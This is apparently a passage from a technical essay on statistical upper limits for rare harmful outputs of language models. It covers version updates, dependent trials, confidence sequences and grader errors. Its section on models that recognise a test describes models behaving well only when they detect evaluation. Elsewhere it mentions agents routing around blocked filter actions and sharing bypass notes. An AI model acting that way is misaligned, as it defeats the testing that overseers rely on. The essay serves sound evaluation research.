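S = [q × p(1 − p)^n + (1 − q) × z(1 − z)^n] / [q(1 − p)^n + (1 − q)(1 − z)^n],

where z = S + (1 − S)/(n + 1). The worst prior puts probability q on a rate of exactly p and the rest on z. If z were much higher, a clean test would almost rule it out, and if it were lower, it would add less to the average. Because S and z depend on each other, the analyst guesses S, computes z and repeats until the values settle.

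With p = 0.1%, α = 1% and c = 90%, the worst expected rate is 11% before any test of the new system. It falls to 0.51% after 10 clean trials and to 0.104% after 1,000, but never below 0.1%, because a prior that puts most of its probability on exactly 0.1% still fits both beliefs. With s = 1 and no old data, the IDM's highest expected rate is 9.1% after 10 clean trials, 0.10% after 1,000 and 0.01% after 10,000. The belief in an improvement is therefore most useful when the new version has had few trials.

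If c is no greater than α, the worst expected failure rate is 100%, however many tests the new system passes, because some prior that fits the developer's beliefs puts all its probability on failure rates near 100%. The method therefore doesn't help a developer who is unsure about both the old version and the update.

### What the belief is worth in the example

In the example with four versions, 1,000 clean trials of the third version give 95% confidence that its failure rate was at most 0.3%. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the fourth version is no worse, and its 200 trials are all clean. A more detailed form of the theorem starts from a full distribution for the third version's failure rate. Here that distribution is Beta(1, 1000), the IDM's most pessimistic posterior. The same kind of worst-case calculation also gives a 95% limit.

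| What the developer assumes | Highest expected rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the update | 0.50% | 1.49% |
| Third version's rate is at most 0.3% (95% sure), fourth is no worse (90% sure) | 0.33% | 0.90% |
| Full distribution for the third version's rate, fourth is no worse (90% sure) | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| Third and fourth versions have the same rate (δ = 1 for the third version only) | 0.08% | 0.25% |

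An explicit belief lowers the limit by between two fifths and two thirds, and pooling with the third version alone lowers it by five sixths. Stating the belief explicitly seems preferable because a reader can dispute the 90%, whereas a discount factor of 0.5 on its own gives them no comparable statement to dispute.

The worst prior depends on the claim being assessed. For the expected rate in the second row, the worst prior places the doubtful probability at a failure rate of about 0.83%. For the 95% limit, it places that probability just above the limit. Salako and Muhammad (2025) therefore call this kind of conservatism relative rather than absolute in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The conservatism also depends on the assumed model, and they cite earlier results in which small departures from independent trials had a large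 effect.

The greatest danger is that the developer's belief in the improvement is false. If the fourth version's true failure rate is 1%, it will pass all 200 trials 13% of the time, and every limit below the first row will then be too low. The method allows for 10% doubt about the improvement, but if the developer should have been only 50% sure, the calculation cannot correct the figure.

It is also hard to justify 90%. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) models a system's reliability as its designed reliability, minus losses from production and use, plus a gain from later changes. Counting later changes as a gain is reasonable when engineers modify equipment in response to known faults. But updates to language models are often meant to make them more capable, and Astra did better than Sol on some safety tests and much worse on another. The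 developer therefore needs a separate value of c for each kind of failure and each operational profile. A record of how often past updates raised the rate of that kind of failure would help, but when failures are rare, the developer can seldom tell whether the rate went up.

### Why the old record can be an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's distribution as the prior for a new version can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose a developer thinks the old version's failure rate was either 0.01% or 10%, with equal probability. If the new version has the same two possible rates and passes 100 trials, the 10% rate is almost impossible and the expected rate is 0.010%.

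Suppose the update would reduce a failure rate of 10% to 1% but leave a rate of 0.01% unchanged. The new version is no worse, but a system with a 1% failure rate passes 100 trials 37% of the time, while one with a 10% rate almost never does. The expected failure rate after a clean test is therefore 0.28%, about 27 times what it would be without the update. A safety fix can easily have this effect if it removes the most obvious failures and leaves the subtle ones.

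Using the old system's failure-rate distribution directly as the prior for the new system can understate the new system's failure rate, and the error grows with the number of tests. Littlewood and colleagues consider an old system whose failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution and a new system that is certainly no worse. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the new system's worst-case expected failure rate is 0.0138%, while using the old distribution as the prior gives 0.0083%.

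The warning applies to posterior values and does not affect the coverage of the pooled upper limit. If every earlier version had a failure rate at least as high as the new one's, the earlier trials would tend to produce at least as many failures as the same number of new trials. With s = 1 and δ = 1, the limit would then still cover the new rate at least 95% of the time. But the developer needs a way to be sure that no earlier version had a lower failure rate than the new one.

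A belief that the old system could never fail can remove the floor on the worst expected rate. In the earlier example with p = 0.1%, adding 50% confidence in this belief lowers the worst expected rate after 10,000 clean trials from 0.1% to 0.0037%. Engineers can sometimes justify such a belief for a small program they have verified. It is hard to justify for a language model, because the model's outputs are partly random and it may give a harmful answer after thousands of refusals.

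### Updates that can only remove failures

The structure of some updates guarantees that the failure rate won't rise. Suppose the developer adds a filter that can replace an output with a refusal but can't write or edit anything else. For the same input and the same random draws in the model's sampling, the new system gives either the old output or a refusal. If a refusal never counts as a failure, every failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one.

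This containment argument lets the developer count old trials at full weight when computing the upper limit. If the unfiltered system had 3,000 clean trials, its limit of 0.10% also holds for the filtered one. The developer can also run the new filter on stored outputs. If 3,000 trials contained four failures and the filter blocks three of them, one failure remains (s = 1) and the 95% limit falls from 0.30% to 0.16%. But if the developer looked at those four failures when designing the filter, the lower limit is not valid, and only the 0.30% limit applies to the filtered system.

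The argument can fail in several ways:

- **The change isn't a pure veto.** Replacing one filter with another can let through outputs that the old filter blocked, and new safety training or instructions can alter any output.
- **A refusal can be harmful.** An assistant that refuses to explain how to treat a severe allergic reaction may cause the harm that the developer is counting.
- **The system tries again after a veto.** Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and a filter meant for a different problem rejects 5% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. If the system generates a new output after each rejection, the share of harmful outputs that reach users rises to 0.12%.
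- **The inputs change.** Users may rephrase a refused request until it succeeds, or the developer may offer the filtered system to a riskier group of users.

Agents are especially prone to the last two problems. When a filter blocks one of an agent's actions, the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal, and its later steps then don't match anything in the old trials.

### Measuring what an update adds

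When the developer can't prove containment, a paired test can measure how far an update departs from it. Sun and colleagues do this for AI agents that analyze data and decide, for instance, whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. A failure is a false positive, where the agent rejects a true null hypothesis. For each proposed update, the method freezes the new version and runs it alongside a reference analysis on newly simulated datasets in which the null hypothesis holds. It then counts how many false positives the update added and how many it removed.

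An upper limit for the new version is

reference limit + upper limit on added failures − lower limit on removed failures.

The method also computes the ordinary exact limit from the new version's own failures and uses the lower of the two limits. It approves the update only if that limit is below the target in every simulated scenario.

Updates that never add a false positive need much less testing. Suppose the target is about 4.5%, the reference limit is one percentage point lower, and the total risk of ever approving a bad version is 0.5%. Then about 720 datasets per scenario are enough to guarantee approval of the first such update, while the general guarantee requires about 23,500 for an ordinary update whose true error rate is one point below the target. The method can even start with a version that rejects only where the reference does, using the reference limit alone.

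Paired testing helps little when failures are very rare. If 200 paired trials show no added failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate of added failures is 1.49%, the same as the direct limit from 200 clean trials. The method works for Sun and colleagues because their reference analysis already makes errors a few percent of the time. A small paired test can't justify carrying over a limit of 0.1%, so the developer needs containment by construction.

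Sun and colleagues also extend containment to a change of language model. If fixed code restricts an analyst to a set of allowed paths, the validator can count a failure whenever any allowed path would fail. The resulting rate is an upper bound for every model restricted to those paths, so the developer can replace the model without testing again. This could work for a customer-service assistant that can only choose among approved replies, but a chatbot that writes free text has so many possible replies that the bound would be useless. The bound also stops applying as soon as an update adds a path. In one of their examples, two statistical tests each have an error rate near 5%, but trying the second whenever the first finds nothing raises the rate to 5.87%.

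### Testing every new version afresh

The remaining option is to set δ = 0 and test each version from the beginning. This gives each limit its stated coverage, but a developer who releases many versions has many chances to approve a bad one. If every proposed version is too dangerous and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

Sun and colleagues control this risk by making each test stricter than the last. The r-th update gets a share of the total permitted error equal to 6/(π²r²), and these shares never add up to more than 1. If the total is 5%, the first version is allowed 3.04% and the tenth 0.03%. To claim a failure rate below 1%, the first version would need 348 clean trials and the tenth 806, compared with 299 for a single test at 95% confidence.

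In Sun and colleagues' simulations with a 5% target, the error rates of deployed analysts reached 9.8% and 18.3% in two applications when every update went ahead without a check. The full procedure kept them at or below 4.5%. It requires fresh data for each version, because a system can be updated to pass a fixed benchmark and still fail on everything else. Sun and colleagues could simulate as many datasets as they needed, and they used fixed code to make the decisions instead of calling a language model. A developer who tests for harmful outputs, however, has to draw new inputs from the operational profile, run the actual system on each one and grade the results.

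## What if the trials are dependent, or unlike deployment?

Testing each frozen version from the beginning removes the problem of change, but the limit still assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the operational profile. If either assumption is wrong, the true failure rate can be far above the limit even though the system hasn't changed.

### Where dependence comes from

Trials are often dependent because testers draw many answers to the same prompt. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of 32 prompts from every checkpoint, for a total of 2,048 per checkpoint. They state that their error estimates are conditional on those prompts. If a developer used the same layout to look for harmful outputs and found none, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate of those 32 prompts would be 0.15%. But if each prompt either always triggers the failure or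 never does, the developer has checked only 32 cases, and the limit for new prompts is 8.9%.

Templates have the same effect on a larger scale. If a developer writes 100 prompts from five templates, and prompts from the same template always succeed or fail together, 100 passes count as only five. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 45%.

Agents can make trials dependent by sharing memory, files or messages. If one agent finds a way around a filter and leaves a note about it, the others may use it too, causing a cluster of failures. Testers can also make trials dependent, because a red-teamer (someone who tries to provoke harmful outputs) who succeeds with a role-play prompt will probably try more role-play.

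Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe control systems whose inputs follow a path over time. Once the path enters a region of inputs that the software can't handle, several failures may occur in a row. In a later paper, they add that a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. An agent working through a long task seems vulnerable to both problems.

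### The design effect

Suppose a developer draws m answers to each prompt, and any two outcomes for the same prompt have correlation ρ. A single outcome has variance v = θ(1 − θ). The sum of m independent outcomes would have variance mv, but here each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρv. The variance for one prompt is therefore

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by this effect gives the number of independent trials that would estimate the rate with the same precision.

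With 100 prompts, 10 answers to each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 trials are therefore equivalent to about 182 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.30% to about 1.6%.

| Correlation within a prompt (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper limit, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
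| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.95% |

Suppose the correlation ρ between failures on the same prompt is 0.5. If one answer to a prompt is harmful, the chance that a second answer is harmful too is θ + ρ(1 − θ), which is about 50% when the failure rate θ is small.

Drawing more answers to the same prompts soon adds little. With 100 answers to each of the 100 prompts, the developer has 10,000 trials, but they provide only as much information as 198 independent ones, and the limit falls only from 1.6% to 1.5%. If the developer instead ran the original 1,000 trials on 1,000 unrelated prompts, the limit would be 0.30%.

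The design effect gives only an approximate limit, because it describes the variance of an average, while the limit after a test with no failures depends on the probability of seeing none. Two systems with the same ρ can therefore have different limits. In the example, the exact limit is 1.5% if a few prompts fail about half the time and the rest never fail, but 1.0% if the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution with the same ρ. The approximation is conservative in both cases, since it gives a higher limit than the exact one.

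The bigger difficulty is that the developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the estimate depends on how often failures occur together. The developer could borrow a value from a milder, more common kind of failure, but it may not apply to the rare one.

A developer who doesn't want to guess how correlated the answers to a prompt are can count each prompt as one trial. If 100 independently drawn prompts, with ten answers each, produce no failures, then at 95% confidence, at most 2.95% of prompts produce a failure within ten answers. The failure rate per answer can't be higher than this share of prompts, so the 2.95% limit applies to it too. The limit holds for any correlation within prompts, but it ignores any extra information from the repeated answers.

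### Failures that follow failures

When trials run in sequence, the order of the outcomes matters as well. Salako and Zhao use a model that Klotz introduced in 1973, which has two parameters. One is the failure rate θ, and the other is the probability r that the trial after a failure also fails. To keep the overall rate at θ, a trial after a success must fail with probability (1 − r)θ/(1 − θ). The chance that n trials are all clean is then

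(1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − r)θ/(1 − θ)]^(n − 1).

If r equals θ, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − θ)^n. If r is larger, failures and successes both cluster. At r = 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of a clean test is 1 − θ however long the test is.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (r) | Chance that a system failing 1% of the time passes 300 trials | 95% upper limit after 300 clean trials |
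|---|---|---|
| Same as θ (independent) | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 22% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 73% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 99% | 95% |

The developer usually doesn't know r and can't estimate it from a test with no failures. Salako and Zhao therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the worst result over all priors that fit a few stated beliefs. The assessor supplies a prior distribution for the failure rate, the probability that successive outcomes are positively correlated and the probability that they are negatively correlated, but doesn't have to say how strong the correlation would be.

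Their theorem gives the combination of these beliefs that leaves the least confidence in a target after a clean test. In that combination, the doubt about positive correlation applies to systems that miss the target, with r = 1, so they nearly always pass. The doubt about negative correlation applies to systems that meet the target, with r = 0, which makes them less likely to pass.

Salako and Zhao apply the theorem to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors used for a secondary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They imagine three assessors who begin with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence that the system meets the target. Each gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative. As tests without failures accumulate, the worst-case confidence of all three rises, then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this eventually happens with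 any probability of positive correlation above zero, if the prior for the failure rate is continuous.

### Why a long clean record can lower confidence

The later paper makes the reason easier to see, because the assessor has to state less. Suppose the assessor believes with probability g that the failure rate is at most ε, a goal stricter than the target b, and gives probability d to positive correlation. Negative correlation has no noticeable effect after clean tests, so it can be left out. If d is no larger than 1 − g, the worst-case confidence that the rate is below b after n clean trials is

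g(1 − ε)^n / [g(1 − ε)^n + (1 − g − d)(1 − b)^n + d(1 − b)].

The three terms in the denominator correspond to a good system, a bad system with independent trials, and a bad system whose trials all have the same outcome. More trials without a failure shrink the first two terms but not the third.

In the table, b is one in 10,000, ε is one in 100,000, g is 75% and d is 1%. In the last column, the goal is instead 75% confidence that the system can never fail, so ε is zero.

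| Clean trials | Confidence if independence is certain | With 1% doubt about independence | With 1% doubt, but the system may be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | practically 100% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

A system that fails once in 100,000 independent trials has only a 0.7% chance of completing 500,000 without a failure. A system that misses the target but always repeats its first outcome can have an almost 99.99% chance of doing so. A clean run therefore fits the second explanation much better, even though the assessor began with only 1% doubt that the trials were independent.

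In practice, perfect correlation represents a test that couldn't have found the failure, perhaps because a script sent only easy inputs. Confidence falls steeply in the third column partly because the worst prior puts every good system at exactly one failure in 100,000. If an assessor spread the same belief over lower rates, confidence would fall more slowly. Still, clean trials don't seem able to remove doubt about the test itself. A developer has to remove it through the test's design, for example by starting fresh sessions, clearing shared files and drawing prompts separately.

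### When dependence does little harm

The table also shows that 1% doubt has almost no effect after 10,000 trials, when ordinary uncertainty about the rate is still large. The doubt matters later, when the assessor wants high confidence in a very low rate.

The effect of doubt about independence also depends on whether the system could be free of faults. Salako and Zhao compare 99% limits after 100,000 tests without a failure. If the system could be free of faults, the limit is 0.0037% under independence and stays close to that when the doubt is small. If it can't be, the limit is 0.0047% under independence, but a doubt of only 0.35% raises it to 10%. The 10% figure is the relevant one for a chatbot, which can hardly be assumed free of faults.

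A few failures among the successes can help, because they show that the outcomes are not all the same, so r can't be exactly 1. In Salako and Zhao's example of self-driving cars, the worst-case confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the required mileage. This works only if the assessor starts with enough confidence in the car. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the belief that the car meets its safety goal, the worst-case confidence stays at zero however far the car drives.

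The Klotz model links each trial only to the one before it, with the same strength throughout the test, so it would miss the dependence created when an agent reads another agent's note hours later. Salako and Zhao suggest checking a claim against progressively more general models. This is sensible, but a record with no failures won't show which model is right.

### Watching the results and stopping when they look good

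A developer can also create dependence by using the results so far to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a system fails exactly 1% of the time, and the developer wants to claim a rate below 1%. The exact 95% upper limit falls below 1% after 299 trials with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. Each test alone would wrongly support the claim just under 5% of the time. But a developer who checks after 299 trials and, if necessary, again after 473 and 628 will make the false claim 9.3% of the time. Further checks would raise that rate.

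Confidence sequences solve this problem. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, built so that all of them contain the true value together with a stated probability. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference from an ordinary interval in the position of the words "for all t":

- Ordinary intervals: for all t, the probability that interval t contains the true value is at least 95%.
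- Confidence sequence: the probability that, for all t, interval t contains the true value is at least 95%.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that the stronger statement is equivalent to coverage at every stopping time. So the developer may stop at the first good result, extend a disappointing test or decide day by day.

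### Betting against a failure rate

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains the method as a game. For each candidate failure rate u, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that failures are rarer than u. If the true rate is u, the bets are fair and the gambler's money is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next bet equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the developer can reject u.

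Suppose the gambler stakes everything on each trial. A fair payoff multiplies the money by 1/(1 − u) after a clean trial and leaves nothing after a failure. After n clean trials the gambler has (1 − u)^(−n) times the starting money, which reaches 20 times when (1 − u)^n falls to 0.05. The value of u that satisfies this is the same limit as in an ordinary clean test. The limit remains valid if the developer watches every trial, but it can never improve after a single failure because the gambler has nothing left to stake.

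A gambler who stakes only half the money survives failures. For u = 1%, each clean trial then multiplies the money by about 1.005, and each failure halves it. The price of being able to stop at any time is a longer test:

| Failures seen | Trials for a limit of 1%, length fixed in advance | Trials for a limit of 1%, half-stake betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 595 |
| 1 | 473 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | 872 |

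The developer can use any row of the last column that the results allow, but the middle column is valid only for a row chosen beforehand. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also develop strategies in which the gambler adjusts the stake as results arrive, fixing each stake before seeing the next outcome.

Betting-based intervals assume that each observation has the same expected value given all the earlier ones. Scores between 0 and 1 can still be dependent in several ways under this assumption, because their spread can change with past results. But when each outcome is either a failure or a success, the expected value is the failure probability, and keeping it constant whatever came before makes the trials independent. These intervals therefore allow testing to stop at any time but don't handle clustered failures.

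### A limit on the average over the trials run

Howard and colleagues need neither independence nor a constant rate. After each trial they bound the average of the failure probabilities that the trials had, where each probability takes the earlier results into account. Their limit depends on how far the outcomes strayed from predictions made in advance. When no failures occur and the prediction is always "no failure", their closed formula for a 95% sequence gives an upper limit of about

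14.9/t after t trials.

This limit is five times the one given by the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure it is 5.0%, and the developer needs nearly 1,500 to get below 1%. Howard and colleagues report that intervals with the full flexibility can be less than twice as wide as the usual ones, but they are comparing large-sample intervals, which are meaningless for a test with no failures. They also describe a numerical version that may give tighter limits than the closed formula.

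The average failure rate over a test can be very different from the current rate. Suppose a system fails at a rate of 0.01% for 9,700 trials, and then a connected tool changes and the rate rises to 0.5% for the last 300. There is an 8% chance that all 10,000 trials pass without a failure, which would give an upper limit of 0.15%. That limit is correct for the average rate, which is only 0.025%, but it is less than a third of the current rate.

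Clustering causes a similar problem even when the system stays the same. Suppose 2% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, and a developer draws ten answers to each of 100 prompts. There is a 13% chance that the test produces no harmful answers. In that case, the first answer to each prompt had a 2% chance of being harmful, and the other nine had no chance because the first was harmless. The average over all the answers is therefore 0.2%, which is below the limit of 1.5%, yet a new prompt still has a 2% chance of failing. The guarantee holds without independence only because it covers the average failure probability in the trials already run, given the results before each one, while the developer wants the failure probability on a new prompt.

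### Testers who follow their successes

When red-teamers steer towards prompts that worked before, the failure rate in the trials depends on which prompts they choose. Suppose role-play prompts make up 1% of real use and fail 5% of the time, while all others fail 0.01% of the time. The failure rate in use is then about 0.06%. A red-teamer who discovers the weakness and spends 80% of the trials on role-play will see failures in about 4% of them. Steering is a good way to find failures, but the failure rate in the trials doesn't estimate how often users will encounter them.

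The developer can correct for steering by choosing each trial partly at random and recording the probability of choosing it. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* for a system that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower "thinking" model. They can measure the fast model's loss only when the slower model also answers, so the system consults the slower model on every question that looks uncertain, and on the others with a small known probability. It then divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which removes the bias towards uncertain questions.

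Yu and colleagues use these corrected losses in a betting game and send more questions to the fast model only once the gambler's winnings pass a threshold. In one test with a permitted loss of 8%, the system stayed within the limit while using the slower model for 19% of questions. They also extend the guarantee to data that change over time.

Rare harms are harder to handle this way. If a tester gives a kind of prompt only a 1% chance of selection, a failure there counts 100 times, and the gambler must bet cautiously to avoid going broke. Yu and colleagues note that this caution slows the game down. If the chance of selection is zero, no correction is possible. It is simpler to keep two sets of trials, one that red-teamers explore freely and one that the developer draws at random and uses for the estimate.

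### Prompts that users send and testers don't

Even a large random sample represents only the inputs the tester drew it from. If the test covers the right topics in the wrong proportions, the most under-represented topic determines how far the test can understate the failure rate in use. Suppose medical questions make up 2% of the test but 10% of use, and no other topic is as under-represented. In the worst case, all the failures are medical, and the failure rate in use is five times the rate in the test. An upper limit of 0.99% from 300 trials without a failure then becomes about 5%.

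Missing topics do more damage. If a share h of real use has no counterpart in the test, and L is the upper limit for the rest, the failure rate in use could be as high as

(1 − h)L + h.

With 3,000 clean trials, L is 0.10%. If the test left out 2% of real use, the combined limit is 2.1%, and a million more clean trials would lower it only to 2.0%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the developer would need the missing share to be smaller than 0.1%, or separate evidence about how the system behaves in that share. Salako and Zhao list such a gap among the pessimistic explanations for a clean record, in which a faulty test generator never produces the inputs that cause failures.

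### Models that recognise a test

A test can contain the same requests as deployment and still differ from it if the model can tell that it is being tested. Invented company names, simulated tools or unusually neat instructions may reveal the test. AISI raised this possibility about its simulated supply-chain attacks.

Suppose a model would produce a harmful output at a rate θ in use, but recognises a share w of the occasions on which it would have failed, and behaves well on those. The failure rate in the test is

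(1 − w)θ.

If L is the upper limit on the failure rate from the test, the upper limit in deployment is L/(1 − w). After 300 trials without a failure, the deployment limit is 2.0% when w is 50% and 9.9% when w is 90%. When w is 100%, the test places no limit on the deployment failure rate.

No interval formula can correct for test recognition, because the counts depend only on the product (1 − w)θ. A system that fails 0.1% of the time and never recognises tests produces the same number of failures in testing, on average, as one that fails 10% of the time and recognises 99% of the relevant tests. More trials would estimate the product more precisely but would not separate w from θ. A wider set of priors, a smaller discount factor or a confidence sequence would not separate them either.

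Measuring how often a model recognises tests overall doesn't determine w either. A model might recognise only half of all test conversations, but w is 100% if that half includes every conversation in which it would have done harm. Asking the model or reading its written reasoning can reveal some cases of recognition, but a model can also react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

The developer can make the trials more like deployment by replaying real users' requests, although a simulated tool may still reveal the test. Grading a random sample of conversations from the deployed system measures the model in actual use, but only after release, when any harmful output in the sample has already reached a user.

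## What if the grader makes mistakes?

Every limit so far assumes that the grader's labels are correct. When failures are rare, even a grader that is right about 99% of harmless outputs can produce far more false flags than real ones. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of trials, and its grader catches 80% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 outputs, about 10 are harmful. The grader flags about 8 of those and about 100 of the harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags are false. If the system failed in 20% of trials, only about one flag in twenty would be false.

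### Correcting the flagged rate

A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a harmless one. Together they determine how often it raises a flag:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

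*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, and estimates the two error rates from outputs whose true labels are known. In the example, the flagged rate is 1.079%, so the formula gives (1.079% − 1%)/(80% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

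The correction is fragile because it subtracts two numbers that are almost equal. If the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.9% when it is 1%, the corrected failure rate more than doubles, from 0.1% to 0.23%. If the developer believes it is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. Mistaking a sensitivity of 80% for 70% raises the result only to 0.11%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prove the same pattern for their own estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. An error in the assumed sensitivity matters θ/(1 − θ) times as much as an equal error in the false-positive rate, or about a thousandth as much when the failure rate θ is 0.1%.

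To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless outputs. Real audits can be far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs taken from different reviewers' reports were similar, and checked its labels on 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The exact 95% interval for that false-positive rate is 0.7% to 9.0%, which is much too wide for estimating a failure rate of 0.1%.

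Having people review every flag takes less work. In the example, they would read about 108 of the 10,000 outputs and discard the 100 false flags. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the false-positive rate is effectively zero, and the only remaining grading errors are missed failures.

### Failures that the grader misses

Without false flags, the flagged rate is the sensitivity times θ, so the developer can divide the upper limit on the flagged rate by the sensitivity to get an upper limit on θ. After 1,000 trials with no flags, the 95% upper limit on the flagged rate is 0.30%. If the grader catches 80% of failures, the limit on θ is 0.30%/0.8, or about 0.37%. If it catches only 10%, the limit is 3.0%.

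This correction has the same form as the one for models that recognise tests, but a grader's sensitivity is easier to measure. The developer can give the grader outputs already known to be harmful. If it catches 61 of 70, its sensitivity is at least 77%, with 97.5% confidence. Combined with an upper limit on the flagged rate, also at 97.5% confidence, this gives an upper limit of 0.48% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence overall. The calculation assumes that the 70 outputs are as easy to recognise as the failures that occur in use. That is doubtful if red-teamers collected them, since a grader may catch blatant harm and miss subtler cases.

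### Why the imprecise Dirichlet model stops learning

The IDM and the Clopper–Pearson method give the same limits when labels are perfect and s = 1, but can give very different limits when labels are imperfect. For the same 1,000 trials without a flag, and the same grader that misses 20% of failures, the IDM's upper limit is 100%.

Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, discovered that grading errors can prevent the IDM from learning from data. If the grader has some positive probability of giving any label to an output of any true category, the IDM's range for the probability that the next output is harmful stays at 0 to 1, however much data arrives. Statisticians call such a range vacuous.

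The reason lies in the IDM's set of priors. Suppose a test produces 300 "harmless" labels:

1. The set contains priors whose expected failure rate t is as close to 1 as anyone likes. These priors put almost all their probability on rates near "always harmful".
2. If the grader is perfect, a system that always fails can never receive a "harmless" label. One such label therefore refutes "always harmful", and even the extreme priors must move to lower rates.
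3. If the grader misses 20% of failures, a system that always fails has a 0.2^300 chance of receiving 300 "harmless" labels. This is about 10^−210, which is tiny but not zero.
4. Some priors in the set favour "always harmful" strongly enough to outweigh even that number. Under them, 300 grading mistakes remain the best explanation, and the expected failure rate stays near 100%.
5. Further labels make the number smaller, but the set always contains a prior that is more extreme still.

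At the other end, priors near "never harmful" treat every flag as a false one, so the lower probability stays at 0.

Only very extreme priors cause this problem. After the 300 "harmless" labels, with s = 1 and no false flags, the expected failure rate is about 0.42% whether t = 0.999 or t = 1 − 10^−100. It jumps towards 100% only when t is within about 10^−207 of 1. The 2005 paper has a similar example with 35 observations, each with a 20% chance of error. The probability of one category is about 34% under nearly all the priors, and rises to 100% only when t is above 0.99999.

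### The conditions of the theorem

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, give the exact conditions. The outputs are independent and share one failure rate, and each label depends only on the true category of its output. The error probabilities are known, and may differ between observations. For the IDM, two rules then hold:

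- The upper probability of a category falls below 1 if and only if at least one observed label could not have come from that category.
- The lower probability of a category rises above 0 if and only if at least one observed label could have come only from that category.

For harmful outputs, the consequences depend on which mistakes the grader can make:

| Grader | Upper probability of harm after "harmless" labels | Lower probability of harm after flags |
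|---|---|---|
| Never errs | below 1 | above 0 |
| Misses some failures, never flags wrongly | stays at 1 | above 0 |
| Flags wrongly, never misses a failure | below 1 | stays at 0 |
| Makes both mistakes | stays at 1 | stays at 0 |

Missed failures alone are enough to make the IDM's upper limit useless for a safety claim. The 2009 paper also extends the result beyond the IDM to any set of priors that starts with a vacuous range for some quantity. The range stays vacuous if the observed labels have a positive probability at the quantity's highest and lowest values and that probability varies continuously near them.

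A grader with a 20% false-positive rate must flag at least 20% of outputs on average. Piatti and colleagues reject applying the ordinary IDM to the flags and then correcting its limits for grading errors, because the IDM ignores this minimum and lets the flagged rate take any value from 0 to 1. With this grader and ten trials without a flag, that method can even give a negative upper probability.

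Their objection doesn't undermine 0.37% as a confidence limit, because the limit's coverage depends on how often a system would pass the test, and a system that always fails would almost never pass. A developer with an imperfect grader should therefore report the corrected Clopper–Pearson limit and not attribute it to the IDM. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that people have applied the IDM successfully while ignoring observation errors, and they leave that paradox unresolved.

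### Ways to make learning possible again

One fix is to exclude the extreme priors. In the example with 300 labels, any cut-off for t between 0.999 and 1 − 10^−200 gives nearly the same highest expected rate, about 0.42%. But any cut-off is hard to justify, because the IDM is supposed to express ignorance.

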